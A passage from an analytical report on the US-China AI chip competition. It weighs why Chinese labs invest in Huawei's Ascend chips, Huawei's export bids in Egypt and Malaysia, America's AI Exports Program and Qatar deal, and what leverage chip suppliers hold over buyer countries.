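| Fear of future bans | Companies buy what they can and keep working on Ascend as insurance |

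The H200 episode fits the second prediction best. Washington approved ten buyers, and they wanted the chips, but Beijing let in only a few. From January to November 2026, Chinese policy limited H200 purchases more than American policy did. Beijing had also wanted self-sufficiency for several years before the 2022 controls.

The bans still explain a good deal, because they created the shortage that gave Huawei its customers and continue to block the chips that Chinese companies want most. Beijing refused the older H200, but it would give up more by refusing a B300, so we can't infer from its reaction how it would respond to an offer of Nvidia's best chips.

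Fear of future bans is the hardest explanation to test, because pressure from Beijing would produce nearly the same behaviour. The fear is reasonable, since Washington changed its rules at least three times in 2025 alone. Each reversal also helped Beijing argue for self-sufficiency, so the causes reinforce one another.

Chinese companies rented Nvidia's chips on a large scale in Malaysia and Singapore, where Beijing's import limits don't cover rented chips and American rules allowed such rentals until mid-November. This suggests that official pressure at home, rather than a preference for Ascend, accounts for much of the difference. But it is only a partial test, because Huawei exports few chips and customers abroad had little Chinese hardware to choose from.

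More detailed evidence could separate the causes. If American bans drive the work on Ascend, a company's contributions to it should fall in the months after the company receives a large shipment of Nvidia chips. If Beijing drives it, contributions should rise after new official guidance, most of all at companies that depend on state customers. If fear drives it, contributions should rise after each American reversal, even at companies with plenty of Nvidia chips.

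On present evidence, offering China more H200s would probably not keep its models tuned mainly for Nvidia, because Beijing decides how many get in and what companies use them for. The stockpile in Hong Kong could be a much better test. If Beijing released all 600,000 chips and let companies use them for inference, a cutback in laboratories' work on Ascend would support Huang's case. If that work continued as before, it would suggest that the laboratories no longer trust the supply of American chips, however many they can buy today.

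## Which stack other countries choose

Inside China, officials can steer companies towards Huawei's chips. Elsewhere, Huawei has to win over customers who can often buy American chips instead. Other countries therefore offer a better test of Huang's prediction that Chinese open models will carry Chinese chips abroad. The prediction combines three things that a country can do separately:

| Step | What it takes | Evidence outside China in late 2026 |
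|---|---|---|
| Using a Chinese model | A download, or an account with a service that runs one | Common |
| Running it on Chinese chips | Buying or renting hardware from Huawei or another Chinese maker | Bids and negotiations |
| Depending on Chinese software and support | Relying on CANN and on engineers who know it | Very little, since it follows from buying the chips |

A bank in Brazil, for example, could download a DeepSeek model and run it on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud company. It would be using a Chinese model but none of Huawei's hardware or software.

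### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese open models were already popular abroad a year ago. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. It also cites the American investor Martin Casado, who said that a significant portion of American start-ups were building on Chinese open models. *Stack battles* (June 2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described DeepSeek as rapidly becoming one of the most popular models in the world, based on a ranking by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models.

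These sources point in the same direction but don't give a reliable market share. Casado was giving an investor's impression, a derived model may have hardly any users, and OpenRouter has data only on its own customers' requests. None of the sources records which chips produced the answers.

Chip sales are better evidence of which hardware other countries use. Bruegel, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity. As of August 2026, nobody had confirmed a sale of Huawei's Ascend chips to an AI data centre outside China. Chinese models on servers outside China must therefore run almost entirely on chips from Nvidia and other non-Chinese companies. So far, American chips have helped Chinese models spread, which is nearly the opposite of what Huang fears.

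Foreign customers can also use Huawei's chips without importing any. DeepSeek serves V4.1-Flash on Ascend systems, so a developer abroad who pays for DeepSeek's own service may be using a Huawei chip in China. This earns revenue for the Chinese stack but creates little lock-in, because the developer doesn't need to learn CANN and can switch to another company that runs the same open model.

Bruegel thinks popular open models are speeding up the growth of Huawei's software ecosystem, because developers who have used DeepSeek's models on Nvidia's chips can try the same models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Most of Bruegel's evidence comes from China, where Huawei has a protected market. Bruegel leaves open whether the ecosystem's growth can sustain itself, as the growth of Nvidia's CUDA has.

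### Huawei's attempts to export Ascend

Huawei's most fully documented bid is in Egypt, where it proposed to build the government's AI data centres within twelve months (Adeli, 2026, *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*). It offered 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training and 600 more, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the centres would serve the armed forces, surveillance and other parts of government. The US State Department responded by assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

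The bid is tiny, as its 2,008 chips would equal at most about 1,000 H100s in rated arithmetic speed. They would be less than 1% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so China's chip shortage need not prevent the sale. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) argues that the deal matters to Huawei as a precedent. It would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts to find customers in the Gulf and South-East Asia.

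Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September and agreed with President Sissi to "expand cooperation" on AI. But according to Lee (2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*), the big technology deal went to Washington.

Malaysia could become a larger customer. In September, Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which aims to keep sensitive government data in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. If it goes ahead, Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. But nothing had been signed and the number of chips was unclear, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei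 AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026).

The choice would also carry a legal risk. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. Stan points out that no government has yet openly ignored this warning.

Neither case gives much support to the idea that countries choose Chinese chips because they use Chinese models. About 70% of the chips in the Egyptian bid are for training, but tuning a finished open model mainly makes inference cheaper. Malaysia's stated aim is control over its data. According to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, the Malaysian government regards the decision as purely commercial. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so much of DeepSeek's recent tuning for the Ascend 950 would not carry over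 to it.

Huawei's earlier failures don't disprove the idea either. Customers may have turned Huawei down because its chips were slower, it had few to spare or they feared Washington's reaction. Huawei is still considering foreign markets, including Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*), though its chairman said this autumn that it had no plans for a full expansion abroad. A fair test would require that Huawei have plenty of chips to sell and that buyers not fear American penalties.

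### The American export programme

The US government is trying to sell complete American stacks before Huawei can supply many customers. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages that run from chips and data systems to models and applications. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they were short of staff for the work.

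In November the department selected the first 33 packages, according to the Chinese newswire Cailianshe. Selection does not mean that a package has been sold. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support with specific export opportunities where they have identified foreign demand. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) notes that any federal help is conditional.

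Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The number of packages it approves is therefore a poor measure of its effect. Better evidence would be a customer that switched from a Chinese offer to an American one because of the terms, and Egypt may become such a case.

The clearest recent deal is between the American and Qatari governments. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities,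 and American officials will monitor compliance. The department says earlier deals in the region had similar requirements.

| | Qatar | Egypt | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | American companies | Huawei, with a rival American offer | Huawei under consideration |
| Size | Up to 300,000 chips | 2,008 chips in Huawei's bid | Budget of about $494 million |
| Latest known position | Export agreement, November 2026 | Competing offers, August 2026 | No supplier chosen, September 2026 |

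Qatar could get up to 300,000 chips over several years. If they were as powerful as the average chip Nvidia makes this year, they would equal about 1.2 million H100s, which is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. Huawei could not match an offer of that size. Malaysia would get fewer than 25,000 chips even if it spent its whole budget on them at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

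American policy is stricter in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department's November rule requires chip licences for countries including Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with headquarters in the United States that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can still build in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one to run its own Nvidia chips. The rule could make Huawei more attractive for the kind of nationally controlled project that Malaysia is planning.

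### How far the telecoms comparison holds

Huang compared AI chips with telecoms, telling Patel that "we don't control our own telecommunications anymore". The comparison works best for government data centres. Telecoms operators keep network equipment for years, and it usually works best with other equipment from the same maker, so an early contract tends to lead to later ones. Chinese state banks also lent money to Huawei's foreign customers, which helped it win contracts in poorer countries. Buying an AI data centre is similar, because the initial cost is large, staff must learn the system and the supplier can offer to arrange the finance. Huawei already knows many of the buyers, since it has sold network equipment to state-linked telecoms companies for decades. Washington seems to have drawn a similar lesson about financing, because the executive order behind its export programme lists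 loans and loan guarantees among the support it can offer.

The comparison with mobile networks works much less well for models. A country can copy an open model's weights onto another company's chips in hours, which it can't do with a mobile network. Making the model run fast on the new chips may take further tuning, which took AMD months with DeepSeek-V4. But people who use the model over the internet don't have to replace anything, and programs written for it can stay largely the same.

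AI chips also become outdated faster than most network equipment. A customer who wants to stay competitive has to choose a supplier again after a few years, and can reuse the building and power supply for another company's chips. Huawei could make enough telecom equipment for customers around the world, but it cannot yet make enough AI chips for China.

### What a supplier could withhold

A country that buys its AI hardware from abroad gives the supplier, and the supplier's government, some power over it. How much depends on what they can withhold:

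| What the supplier withholds | Effect on the customer | How far open code and weights help |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and spare parts | Existing machines keep running, but capacity cannot grow and shrinks as parts fail | Only by making it easier to move to another maker's chips |
| Software updates and engineers' help | Current models keep running, but new ones may run slowly or not at all | A good deal, if the customer has skilled engineers |
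| Access to a model or chips hosted abroad | The service stops at once | The customer can run an open model elsewhere, if it can find enough chips |

The United States can restrict new chips quickly. It released its South-East Asian rule on 15 November. By 26 November Nvidia had halted chip shipments to the region, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Washington also says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, for example by restricting imports from them or further tightening their access to chips.

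The United States can also gain influence while chip exports continue. Qatar has to accept American security terms, and American companies will operate up to two thirds of the chips. A customer using a data centre run by an American company also depends on that company's willingness to keep serving it.

A Chinese supplier would gain similar powers, though so few countries have bought Ascend chips that there is no comparable example of a supplier using them. Huawei's chips are also in short supply, so a government with 2,008 of them might struggle to replace them or buy more, simply because Chinese customers want the same chips.

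Losing software support would hurt more gradually, as it did for owners of Nvidia's Hopper chips, who had no kernels for Kimi K3. Huawei's stack could leave a country more independent in this respect than Nvidia's, because CANN's source code is public and a foreign customer's engineers could in principle fix faults and add new models themselves. Nvidia's customers could do this only in the open layers above CUDA, such as PyTorch and vLLM, since CUDA's own source code is not public.

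However, few countries have many engineers who could use that freedom. China's own developers have relied heavily on Huawei's engineers to make Ascend work well. The United States could also still act against a country that chose Huawei, since the American warning about the 910C applies to chips that Huawei sells. A country would be safer if it kept chips from two suppliers and used open models that already run well on both, but it would have to pay for tuning twice.

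### Europe's position

Europe buys AI stacks more than it competes to supply them. Bruegel finds that Europe has no AI chip designer of global importance and no software platform comparable to CUDA or CANN. Europe has strong AI research and makes the lithography machines that chip factories need. But in Bruegel's view, most of the profit goes to companies that control chip design and the software platform, such as Nvidia, which earns margins of 70% to 80% on its chips.

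Bruegel links Europe's gap in AI software to its gap in chip design. Compiler engineers need to work closely with chip designers, so Europe would find it much harder to build a competitive software platform without large chip designers of its own. Huawei's work on both its Ascend chips and CANN, the software platform for them, supports this.

The analysis recommends targeted industrial policy to add computing capacity. It also suggests that Europe invest in open-source software and specialise in areas where it has an advantage, such as AI for cars and climate modelling. It leaves open whether this would give Europe real sovereignty or only reduce its dependence. Reduced dependence seems more likely for now. Open models, including Chinese ones, already let European companies change models fairly easily, but the companies still need foreign chips to run them.
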